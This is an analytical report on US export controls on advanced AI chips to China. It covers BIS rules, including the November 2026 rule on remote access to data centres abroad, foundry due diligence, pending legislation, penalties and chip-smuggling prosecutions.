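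Nvidia's A100, the main AI chip before the H100, met both tests. It performs 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, and 312 × 16 is 4,992. Its links run at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia slowed the links to 400 gigabytes per second, kept the arithmetic speed the same, and sold the result in China as the A800. It then made much the same change to the H100 to produce the H800. These chips were legal to export, and the slower links were a modest handicap for a skilled team. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

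In October 2023, BIS removed the test for links and introduced the present limits on TPP and performance density, which covered both the A800 and the H800. Nvidia responded with the H20, which was just below the new limits. Both times, Nvidia reduced the features BIS measured and kept others that customers valued. In December 2024, BIS added a third part to the entry to cover high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor in an AI accelerator, because Chinese chipmakers needed to import them.

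In its last week, the Biden administration published the much more ambitious AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country and used exceptions to sort countries into three groups. Buyers in 18 close allies could import chips fairly freely. Most other countries each had an allowance of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 49,900 H100s, and approved data centres could receive more. Exports to countries under an American arms embargo, including China, remained largely blocked. BIS presented the exceptions as a way to build secure AI ecosystems in places that raise no security concerns.

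The rule also controlled the weights of unpublished models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that are needed to run it. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, BIS added a separate foreign direct product rule for weights, which covered certain models trained abroad on chips made with American technology or equipment. This would have extended American jurisdiction from chipmaking equipment to the chips and then to the models trained on them.

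The AI Diffusion Rule never took practical effect. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it, but two days before that deadline the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined the announcement in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). It found that the rule was still legally in effect because BIS had never completed the procedure for repealing it. It also found that the press release announcing non-enforcement was itself a rule, which the Commerce Department should have submitted to Congress. Commerce had argued that it was only explaining how it would use its discretion.

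Eighteen months after the announcement, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, effective 19 November. It removed the worldwide licence requirement, the control on model weights and most of the exceptions. Licensing requirements for most countries returned to roughly what they were before 2025. BIS added a requirement for five countries that it considers likely routes for diverting chips: Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

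### The H20 and the H200

BIS can restrict exports of a chip that is below the limits in 3A090, as it did with Nvidia's H20. In April 2025 it notified Nvidia that the company needed a licence to send China the H20 or any chip with similar memory or interconnect bandwidth. Because BIS can impose a licence requirement by notifying a single company, it did not have to publish a rule or change 3A090. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments.

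In July the administration said it would grant the licences after all, and in August President Trump announced that Nvidia would pay the government 15% of its revenue from the sales. The payment was legally questionable because the Act prohibits fees for licence applications and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Later that month, Nvidia reported that the government had not published any regulation to put the payment into effect.

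In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a far stronger chip, if the government received 25%. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the rule that moved such chips to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The table applies those limits to the manufacturers' published figures.

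| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Below both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,920 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The TPP limit is less than half a percent above the MI325X's TPP, so BIS seems to have chosen it to fit existing products. It is more than four times the threshold that puts a chip on the control list. The H200 remains a controlled item, and BIS can still refuse any license application.

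The applicant must show that sales to China will not delay any order from an American customer or divert factory capacity from chips for the American market. Total sales of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the amount sold for use in the United States, measured in total processing performance (TPP) from the product's launch to the date of the application. If American customers had bought 400,000 H200s, Chinese customers could buy up to 200,000. The cap depends on past American purchases of the same product, so it will stop growing once American buyers have moved on to newer chips.

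The chips may not go to military or weapons users, and a buyer that rents them out may not give such users remote access. The buyer also needs BIS's agreement to pass model weights trained on the chips to anyone not disclosed in the application. BIS therefore kept a control on weights as a licence condition for one class of chip while it was abandoning the general control.

An independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must also test a sample from every shipment, and the testing must take place there. Chips made in Taiwan must therefore pass through the United States on their way to China. The day before the rule took effect, Trump used a different statute to impose a 25% tariff on imports of certain advanced chips, including the H200. The tariff let the government collect its share without an export tax or a licence fee, which probably explains why BIS left direct shipments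 from Taiwan to China under a presumption of denial.

### Headquarters and owners

BIS introduced the headquarters test on 17 November 2023 to stop Chinese companies from buying chips through subsidiaries in other countries. It covers headquarters in Macau and in Country Group D:5, the countries under an American arms embargo. The test applies to both tiers of AI chips in 3A090, the matching computers in 4A090, and related products in other entries, such as network equipment that contains a controlled chip (Holland & Knight, 2026).

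For about a year, companies disagreed with BIS over whether part of this test was still in force. BIS had put the test in a section of the EAR about end users in 2023. The AI Diffusion Rule then moved the part covering the most powerful chips, such as the H100, to another section and merged it with the new worldwide licence requirement. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, a company selling H100s to a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Malaysia could reason that the old provision no longer covered the sale and that BIS was not enforcing the new one.

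The Bureau of Industry and Security rejected this reading in its guidance of 31 May 2026. It argued that it had suspended only the Diffusion Rule's new requirements, and that the headquarters test predated them. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) describes the guidance as a response to confusion in the industry.

BIS has the better argument on the text, because nobody had repealed the headquarters test and the GAO had confirmed that the regulations containing it were still law. But the confusion was reasonable, because less than three weeks before the guidance, the GAO had described the non-enforcement policy as a blanket suspension of the Diffusion Rule's licensing requirements, without mentioning any exception for older duties. The guidance also allowed genuine data-centre operators to go on using and servicing the chips they already had, "until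 further notice", which suggests BIS knew that some of them had bought chips without a licence. The November 2026 rule restated the test and removed the provisions that had caused the confusion.

The test does not cover a firm in Singapore that merely has several Chinese minority shareholders. A firm that actually moves its head office out of China may also escape it.

BIS tried a different ownership test for the Entity List. A listing had applied only to the company named, so a listed firm could buy through a legally separate subsidiary. In September 2025 a BIS rule extended the restrictions automatically to any company at least 50% owned by one or more listed parties. China reacted angrily and announced sweeping controls on rare earths the following month. The two governments then reached a truce, and BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended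 the rule.

The suspension was to end on 9 November 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it to 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) linked the extension to the truce. The suspension makes little difference for the most powerful AI chips, since Chinese-owned buyers already need a licence under the headquarters test. It matters more for less advanced chips, components and machine parts, which a listed company's subsidiary may still be able to buy without a licence.

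### Chinese AI and Chinese chips

Supporters argue that these controls deny Chinese developers the computing power to build the best models. Critics, including Jensen Huang when he was Nvidia's chief executive, have argued that the controls protect Chinese chipmakers from foreign competition at home. Both can be right, since a control can hold back this year's Chinese models and also help finance a rival chip industry.

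Chinese developers have described a shortage of computing power. In the December 2025 technical report on its V3.2 model, DeepSeek acknowledged that the model had narrower knowledge of the world than the leading proprietary models because DeepSeek had used less computing power to train it. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while American labs could devote much of theirs to research. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American labs within three to five years at 20% or less. Developers may like to blame hardware for their shortcomings, but Chinese companies were also renting large amounts of computing power abroad, which suggests that they lacked enough chips at home. BIS wrote its November 2026 rule to stop this renting.

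Huawei's roadmap for its Ascend chips, published in September 2025, also points to a lasting gap. The Ascend 950, planned for 2026, would perform a quadrillion operations per second at 8 bits, which gives it a TPP of 8,000, about half that of the H200. The Ascend 960, planned for the end of 2027, would reach 16,000, roughly matching the H200, which Nvidia began shipping in 2024. Huawei compensates by connecting thousands of chips into one system, which uses a lot of electricity, but it also has trouble making enough chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year.

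There is also strong evidence that controls have encouraged substitutes. Huang said in May 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from 95% to about 50% in four years, and in October he put it at zero. He had an interest in stressing the damage, but Chinese companies were clearly switching suppliers. In January 2026 the developer Zhipu released an image model that it said it had trained entirely on Huawei hardware.

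It is harder to know how much of this the controls caused. China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the first AI chip rule, and would have backed domestic suppliers in any case. The controls gave Chinese customers a reason to buy from those suppliers before their products were competitive. Relaxing the controls has not reversed the switch. The United States agreed to license the H20, but China banned it. The United States then licensed the H200, but by November 2026 Nvidia was no longer shipping it to China. American sales can keep Chinese developers dependent on American chips only if Beijing allows it, and its ban on the H20 suggests it may not.

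The Act requires the Commerce Department to have a process for assessing whether a foreign product is comparable in quality to a controlled one and available in large enough quantities to make the control ineffective. On the evidence from 2025 and early 2026, Huawei's chips met neither condition when compared with Nvidia's best, though they came closer to matching the H20. The controls therefore appear to have slowed Chinese AI while speeding up the replacement of American chips. How long the slowdown lasts depends largely on whether Chinese factories can get better memory and better machines, many of which come from the Netherlands and Japan.

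### Three bills in the defence bill

Congress may soon write some of these controls into statute. By October 2026 the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the annual defence bill, as Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, record. The compromise text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, lists three export control bills among its contents:

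- The AI Overwatch Act, as the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in January 2026, would let Congress review and block licences for advanced AI chips to China and other adversaries, much as it can with arms sales.
- The Chip Security Act, as introduced, would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location, and would require exporters to report signs of diversion.
- The MATCH Act, as introduced, concerns chipmaking machines. It would press allied governments to adopt controls equivalent to the American ones and extend American jurisdiction over their companies' products if they did not.

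Negotiators may have changed these provisions in the compromise. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reported on 9 December that the text was going to the House Rules Committee that day and would then need final votes in both chambers. Bloomberg expected Congress to pass it within days, after which it would need the President's signature. BIS undid the AI Diffusion Rule with a new rule, but it could not undo provisions enacted by Congress that way.

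## The United States rule of November 2026 on data centres abroad

A Chinese company that rents an H100 in Malaysia never receives the chip, and for years BIS did not consider renting out computing power an export. In January 2009 it issued an advisory opinion that supplying computing capacity over a network falls outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains BIS's reasoning that if a customer uses rented computers to create controlled technology and then downloads it abroad, the exporter is the customer rather than the cloud provider. In 2014 BIS added that a customer who runs a program in the cloud without downloading it has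 not received an export of software. BIS wrote these opinions in response to particular companies' questions, years before the first AI chip controls, but the cloud industry built its compliance systems around them.

The gap mattered much more once the United States began to control AI chips. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes renting as "a path of least resistance" for companies that cannot import the chips. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) cites an Institute for Progress estimate that computing power rented abroad makes up 23% of China's total in 2026 and could reach 32% in 2027. About two-thirds of the rented capacity is in Southeast Asia.

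BIS closed much of this gap with the rule it published on 19 November 2026. The rule requires a licence for sending a chip to a data centre, or for changing what a data centre does with it, when the person responsible knows that the centre will supply a large amount of computing power to certain customers. Logging in does not require a licence. The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence", or SI, for AI, following an executive order.

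### Section 744.24

The new control is in section 744.24 of the EAR. It covers the advanced chips and computers in entries 3A090 and 4A090, some related products, and the associated software and technology. It does not cover high-bandwidth memory sold separately. An exporter needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that the items are for a data centre that will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to or for a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo.

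The headquarters test had applied to the company acquiring the chips. Section 744.24 applies the same test to the data centre's customers. A Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba counts as a Chinese customer, while the Shanghai branch of a German carmaker does not. The rule also covers indirect access, such as access through a reseller.

Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer knowledge from a deliberate failure to ask. BIS also expects data centres, foundries and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers.

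The Federal Register text covers data centres "wherever located". Countries under American arms embargoes matter because the customers have their headquarters there. Some press accounts misunderstood this, including *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), which reported that the restrictions apply to data centres in those countries. A rule limited to data centres in China would have added little, since sending advanced chips to China already required a licence.

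BIS will review applications case by case, which is formally more lenient than the presumption of denial for sales of the most powerful chips to China. Under these rules, a Japanese operator that wants to rent Nvidia B200s to a Chinese company has a better chance of approval than a seller that wants to ship the same chips to Shanghai.

The control also removes the usual allowance for foreign products in which controlled American parts make up only a small share of the value. According to Morrison Foerster, companies can't rely on this allowance if anyone in the supply chain knows of a prohibited use. Putting a controlled American chip in a much more expensive foreign system does not exempt it from the rule.

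### Twelve million TPP in chips

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the threshold works out as

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips,

or 95 servers with eight chips each. With the newer B200, which has a TPP of 36,000, it takes only 334 chips. The imaginary order of a hundred H100 servers adds up to 12,665,600 TPP, slightly above the threshold. Its operator would exceed the limit only by renting nearly all of them to Chinese companies or others that the rule covers.

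Most AI data centres are large enough to exceed the threshold, and Garcia Herrero calls it low enough to cover almost any of them. But as Morrison Foerster describes the control, it counts only the computing power that goes to the covered customers. An operator with 10,000 H100s that rents 500 to one Chinese company and the rest to companies from elsewhere would stay below the limit.

Training DeepSeek's V3 model on 757 chips would take about five months, assuming they ran as efficiently as DeepSeek's own. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours, or just under two months on its 2,048 H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. A Chinese developer could therefore stay below the threshold and still train a model of late 2024 quality, but it could not keep up with laboratories that use far larger clusters.

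The rule adds up the chips in "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator therefore cannot avoid the limit just by dividing chips between buildings. If it rents a Chinese company 400 H100s in Malaysia and another 400 in Thailand, and runs the two sites as one system, it crosses the threshold. The law firm suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the capacity that serves covered customers from the rest. It also recommends that companies send BIS comments on the threshold and on how chips are added up across sites.

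A customer could still rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected operators. Training a single model on all of them would be very hard, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. Running a finished model to answer users' questions would be much easier, since each site could have its own copy. BIS says it wants to limit both the training and the running of advanced models, but the threshold is likely to limit training more effectively than running.

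The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that online retailers and social media companies use to choose which products or videos to show. BIS argues that these don't pose the same threat to national security. The exemption spares Chinese shopping and video apps much disruption abroad, but it may be difficult to police. The same chips can rank videos during the day and train a language model at night, and an operator that rents out whole servers may not see what they are being used for. ByteDance, for example, runs TikTok's recommendations and also develops large language models.

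### Chips that are already installed

The Act counts a change in an item's end use or end user within a foreign country as a transfer, so the rule can apply long after delivery. Suppose a Thai operator buys 1,000 H100s for a Japanese customer, and three years later the customer leaves and a Chinese company wants the capacity. The operator needs a licence before it accepts the new customer, even though the chips stay in the same racks. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even if the current holder of the chips had no part in the original sale, so someone who buys a second-hand data centre also takes on the duty.

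Data centres that were already serving covered customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. A pending application is not enough, so they depend on BIS to process applications quickly. Johnson reported that the 90 days were for companies with pending or ongoing chip sales, but in the Federal Register text the period is for existing data-centre services. Shipments already on their way have a separate 30-day allowance, subject to conditions.

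Under the rule, an operator that continues without a licence will "face future export restrictions", a threat to cut off its supply of new chips. BIS may have chosen this penalty because an operator that keeps serving the same customer with the same chips is not obviously exporting or transferring anything. For a company that has to replace its hardware every few years, losing access to Nvidia's chips could be worse than a fine.

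### The licence duty for five countries

Shipments and reexports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and transfers within these countries, now need a licence regardless of who the data centre's customers are. BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser.

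This duty does not apply if the company receiving the chips, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in the United States, provided the seller reports the transaction. But the exclusion does not cover section 744.24. An American cloud company can import H100s into Malaysia without a licence and rent them to Japanese customers, but it needs a licence if it plans to rent a thousand of them to a Chinese company. In each case in the table, the operator's ultimate parent is in the country named.

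| Operator and customers | Licence under the five-country duty? | Licence under section 744.24? |
|---|---|---|
| American operator in Malaysia, Japanese customers | No, if the seller reports | No |
| American operator in Malaysia, 1,000 H100s for a Chinese company | No, if the seller reports | Yes |
| Malaysian operator in Malaysia, Japanese customers | Yes | No |
| German operator in Germany, 1,000 H100s for a Chinese company | No | Yes |
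| German operator in Germany, 500 H100s for a Chinese company | No | No |

The imaginary order would need a licence because the servers are going to Malaysia and also because the operator's parent company is Chinese. Section 744.24 would also require a licence if the operator rented at least 758 of the chips to Chinese companies.

In the rule, BIS also warns governments that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or a lower status in the American export control system. It may also put the foreign companies involved on the Entity List. Import restrictions would hurt exporters who have nothing to do with AI, so the threat gives a government like Thailand's a reason to watch its data centres even if its own law does not control them.

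### Foundries and packagers

A Chinese company that can neither buy nor rent Nvidia's chips could have a foundry in Taiwan or South Korea make chips to its own design. The foundry knows the circuit layout but may have to rely on the company's word about what the chip is for. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) therefore established a presumption that a logic chip made with an advanced process is a data-centre AI chip in the upper tier of 3A090, unless the foundry or packager can show otherwise in one of several ways.

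The Korean trade press has followed these routes closely because Samsung is one of the few companies able to make such chips. 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, explains that the presumption covers processes of 16 or 14 nanometres and below. There were three ways around it:

- The designer had approved or authorised status with the US government.
- The foundry verified the chip itself.
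- A packaging company on an approved list verified that the finished chip had fewer transistors than a set limit, normally 30 billion.

Small and medium-sized designers without approved status relied mainly on the last two. The November rule closes both to any designer located in one of the five countries, or in a country in certain groups that BIS treats as a concern, including China and Russia. It also closes them to any designer whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these countries. Unless these designers obtain approved or authorised status, the foundry now needs a licence wherever American law requires one for an upper-tier AI chip.

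The change responds to a workaround similar to the one the performance density test was meant to stop. A Chinese company could set up a front company in Malaysia and divide a large AI processor into smaller chips that each pass the transistor count. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so three equal parts would each have fewer than 30 billion. Counting transistors is simple, but it can't show that a customer intends to rejoin the parts.

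Honest designers will bear some of the burden. Suppose a Malaysian start-up designs a security-camera chip with 10 billion transistors and has TSMC make it with an advanced process. Previously, an approved packager could have confirmed the transistor count and removed the presumption. Now the start-up has to seek approved status for a product that is far below the AI chip thresholds. Korean companies may also lose business, since six of the 24 approved packagers are Korean, including Samsung Electronics and Nepes.

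### The dispute over authority

BIS describes section 744.24 as "a logical extension of existing controls". It argues that a company covered by the headquarters test should not be able to get the chips' computing power through the cloud instead. The rule is hard to fault as policy, because a rented H100 trains a model as well as one the company owns, but it is less certain that the Act allows it.

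The legal case for the rule is strongest for new shipments, because a chip crosses a border and officials have long required export licences based on what the buyer will do with the goods. The case is weaker when an operator changes customers, because BIS then has to treat the person who logs in as a new end user, or treat renting to that person as a new end use. Operators can cite the 2009 opinion against this, although it concerned exports and did not decide what counts as a transfer within a foreign country. The case is weakest when an operator keeps the same customers and changes nothing else. Wiley concludes that the rule considerably narrows BIS's earlier position but does not completely overturn it.

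Morrison Foerster writes that the rule also makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that gave Chinese companies remote access. If a Malaysian company bought servers to fill a contract with a Chinese tenant, BIS could argue that the chips were always for the tenant and needed a licence under the headquarters test. The company could reply that it bought and kept the chips itself, and that BIS had said for years that selling computing capacity was not an export. If the company was found to have needed a licence, it could face penalties even if its lawyers had approved the deal.

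Congress has been considering a more direct solution, the Remote Access Security Act, which would add remote access to the activities that BIS can license and punish. The House passed an early version in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, reintroduced the bill in April 2025, and the House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. According to Latham & Watkins, the bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item under American jurisdiction over a network from a different location. The Secretary of Commerce must also determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The definition covers negligent, reckless and deliberate access.

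Opponents of the November rule can use the bill as evidence that BIS lacked the power. Senator Dave McCormick, who introduced the Senate version with Ron Wyden, said that under current law BIS "has no authority to require a license" when foreigners train models on American chips remotely. But he had reason to stress the gap because he was promoting the bill, and he was talking about remote access itself, which BIS has avoided licensing directly. Congress also sometimes passes laws to confirm a power an agency already claims.

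The bill would go further than the rule by letting BIS control the rental of chips inside the United States, because every item there is under American jurisdiction. If Nvidia sells chips to a data centre in Virginia, it does not export them, and a Chinese company can then rent them without any transfer in a foreign country. Section 744.24 therefore does not appear to cover the sale or the rental. The bill could also apply to software and other technology. BIS would still have to write regulations specifying which kinds of access need a licence.

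Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access*, warns that the bill could significantly disrupt cloud companies, which have operated for nearly twenty years on the understanding that providing computing power is not an export. The Senate had not passed the bill by early December, and press reports did not list it among the three export control bills in the compromise defence bill.

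### Objections from industry and abroad

The choice of the five countries has drawn criticism. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that BIS gave no country-by-country evidence, and that a busy port or a growing data-centre industry does not prove that a country tolerates smuggling. It also asks whether BIS could have achieved as much by better enforcing its existing rules. BIS can cite the investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) describes as suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The investigation helps to explain why BIS included Singapore and Malaysia, where Megaspeed used data centres, but does little to explain why it included Brazil.

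Southeast Asian companies could also lose much more than the wording of the rule suggests. Garcia Herrero estimates that 32% of the data-centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia is linked to China through owners or known tenants. If every unknown tenant were Chinese, the figure would be 63%. The range is wide because operators disclose little about their customers, which lends some support to BIS's demand for more checks. Local banks are also exposed, because lenders from the region supplied 31% of the $48 billion in syndicated loans raised for its data centres since 2023, and some of those loans depend on rent from Chinese tenants.

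The exclusion for American companies gives them an advantage over local competitors. A Malaysian operator with no Chinese customers must wait for a licence, while an American operator nearby can install the same chips after the seller files a report. BIS justifies the licence requirement by the risk of diversion, and American authorities can more easily investigate and punish a company whose parent is in the United States. But this doesn't help a reputable Malaysian firm that is losing customers while it waits. A faster licensing route for operators that submit to audits would address this problem without giving up much control.

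BIS (2026) says the United States still wants other countries to adopt American technology for legitimate commercial purposes. Malaysia has already taken a cooperative step by advising data centre operators not to serve seven companies on an American blacklist, including Megaspeed, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026).

The rule is already in force, but companies and governments can send comments to BIS until 19 January 2027. Garcia Herrero expects the rule's future to depend on talks between the United States and China before their trade truce ends on 10 January, because China can use its control of rare earths to press for concessions. If BIS keeps the rule, rental prices for AI chips and Malaysia's server imports should give early signs of whether Chinese tenants are leaving.

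## How the United States punishes illegal chip exports

An exporter who ignores a licence requirement risks fines, prison and a ban on trading in American goods. The U.S. Code's export control section *Penalties* (§ 4819) sets the maximum for each. It also bars anyone from buying, storing, transporting, financing or servicing an item if they know that someone has broken the rules in connection with it or is about to. In the imaginary order of a hundred servers, the Dutch trader, the shipping agent in Singapore and the operator's bank could all be liable without having exported anything.

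The section also forbids false statements and requires companies to keep what they tell the Commerce Department about a licence up to date. If the Malaysian operator obtained a licence by saying that all its customers were Japanese, it would have to notify the department in writing as soon as it learned that this was about to change.

### Fines, prison and the loss of export privileges

A person who wilfully breaks the controls faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. Courts generally take "wilfully" to mean that the person knew the conduct was unlawful. Anyone convicted also forfeits the goods, any property used in the crime and the gross proceeds. For a large order, this forfeiture can cost much more than the fine.

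Civil penalties require no proof of intent. For each violation, BIS can demand either a fixed sum or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Congress set the fixed sum at $300,000 in 2018, and annual adjustments for inflation had raised it to $374,474 by January 2025. For an unlicensed sale worth $10 million, the maximum civil penalty is

2 × $10,000,000 = $20,000,000.

The fixed sum matters only for transactions below about $187,000, which is less than the usual price of one server with eight H100s. If the seller also lied in the export paperwork, BIS could treat the lie as a second violation with its own penalty.

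BIS can impose a civil penalty on a seller that ships an H100 server to Shanghai without a licence, even if the seller innocently misread the control list. Other duties, such as the November 2026 rule on data centres, apply only to a company with "knowledge", which officials can infer from a deliberate failure to ask. For example, a customer might claim to be Thai but ask for delivery to a freight forwarder and refuse to name the data centre. A seller that suspects the claim is false and decides not to ask has "knowledge". To send the seller's managers to prison, prosecutors would have to prove to a jury that the managers acted wilfully.

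The most serious threat to a large company is that BIS can revoke its licences and forbid it to export, reexport or transfer controlled items. After a criminal conviction, the ban can last ten years and extend to affiliated companies and people. BIS can also issue a temporary denial order before any conviction to prevent an imminent violation. In 2018 BIS cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from the American components it depended on, and within weeks ZTE had stopped its main business.

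### Settlements with Cadence and Applied Materials

BIS has not gone that far with large American suppliers. Cadence, one of the main makers of chip design software, agreed in July 2025 to plead guilty to conspiracy and pay about $140 million in combined criminal and civil penalties. Its Chinese subsidiary had sold about $45 million worth of design tools to the National University of Defense Technology, a military university on the Entity List that was buying under another name.

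Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, settled a case over export violations in February 2026. According to BIS (2026), the company shipped machines called ion implanters to its Korean subsidiary for assembly and then to a Chinese customer on the Entity List, without applying for a licence. Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026) identifies the customer as SMIC, China's largest chip foundry, and counts 56 unlawful reexports. The company paid about $252 million, which was twice the machines' value of about $126 million and the most the law allows.

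The two cases differ in what the companies knew. Employees of Cadence's subsidiary helped hide who the customer was. Applied Materials (2026) attributed its shipments to a "misunderstanding of the applicability" of the regulations, and the Justice Department closed its investigation without bringing charges. BIS could still collect the maximum penalty because civil liability doesn't depend on intent.

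Both companies kept their export business. Applied Materials has annual revenue of about $28 billion, so the penalty equalled a little over three days' sales, but it was much more than the company could have earned from the illegal shipments.

### Prosecutions over Nvidia chips

In the AI chip cases, prosecutors have mostly charged individuals, from the owners of small trading firms to senior staff of a large server maker. On 8 December 2025, the Department of Justice announced Operation Gatekeeper in *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty that October to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025, they and others had used false shipping papers to export or try to export at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. CyberScoop puts the number of chips at more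 than 7,000. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison. The government also seized over $50 million in Nvidia products and cash. It charged two other men, Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong, who have pleaded not guilty, according to The Wire China.

The Wire China notes that on the same day, the Trump administration said it would let Nvidia sell China the H200, one of the models the ring had been smuggling. This weakens the warning to other traders, who could see the government treating the same chip as a grave threat in court and as a source of revenue in trade policy. It doesn't excuse the defendants, because they had no licence when they acted.

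A larger case followed in March 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes an indictment of Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of an American server maker, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker. The indictment does not name the server maker, but the press has identified it as Super Micro Computer. Prosecutors allege that the men passed off a company in Southeast Asia as the final user of servers bound for China, and set up thousands of non-working replicas to mislead the manufacturer's auditors and a Commerce Department inspector.

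Many press reports call this a $2.5 billion smuggling case, using the value of all the servers the Southeast Asian company bought in 2024 and 2025. The indictment gives a figure for diversion to China only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth of servers went there. Prosecutors have not given a total, which could be much higher.

Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). On 8 December, the U.S. Department of Justice added a Chinese businessman, Shuwei Shao, to the case and alleged that some of the servers were for Megaspeed, the Singapore-based company that had already drawn American suspicion, and its customers (*Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). Oreskovic writes in *DOJ charges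 three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (2026) that this appears to be the first time American law enforcement has officially linked Megaspeed to chip smuggling. Liaw is awaiting trial, while Chang and Shao remain at large, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

The government has brought several other cases. In October 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) announced charges against Greg Lui, the owner of a California technology company, who allegedly sent servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes a Florida case against four people. MCAC's *Chinese National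 and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle Artificial* (2026) covers three more people accused of seeking millions of dollars' worth of chips to ship through Thailand.

### How many chips reached China

Every estimate of the total number of smuggled chips depends heavily on assumptions, because smugglers don't disclose their sales. The best known comes from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In June 2025 it estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had reached China illegally in 2024, with 140,000 as its central figure. It worked from public reports of smuggling and allowed for unreported smuggling. The range is wide because so little is known about the unreported part.

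In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had entered China in three months, based on sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people in the trade. This estimate has a firmer basis in documents, but it covers a short period just after the United States restricted the H20, when demand may have been unusually high.

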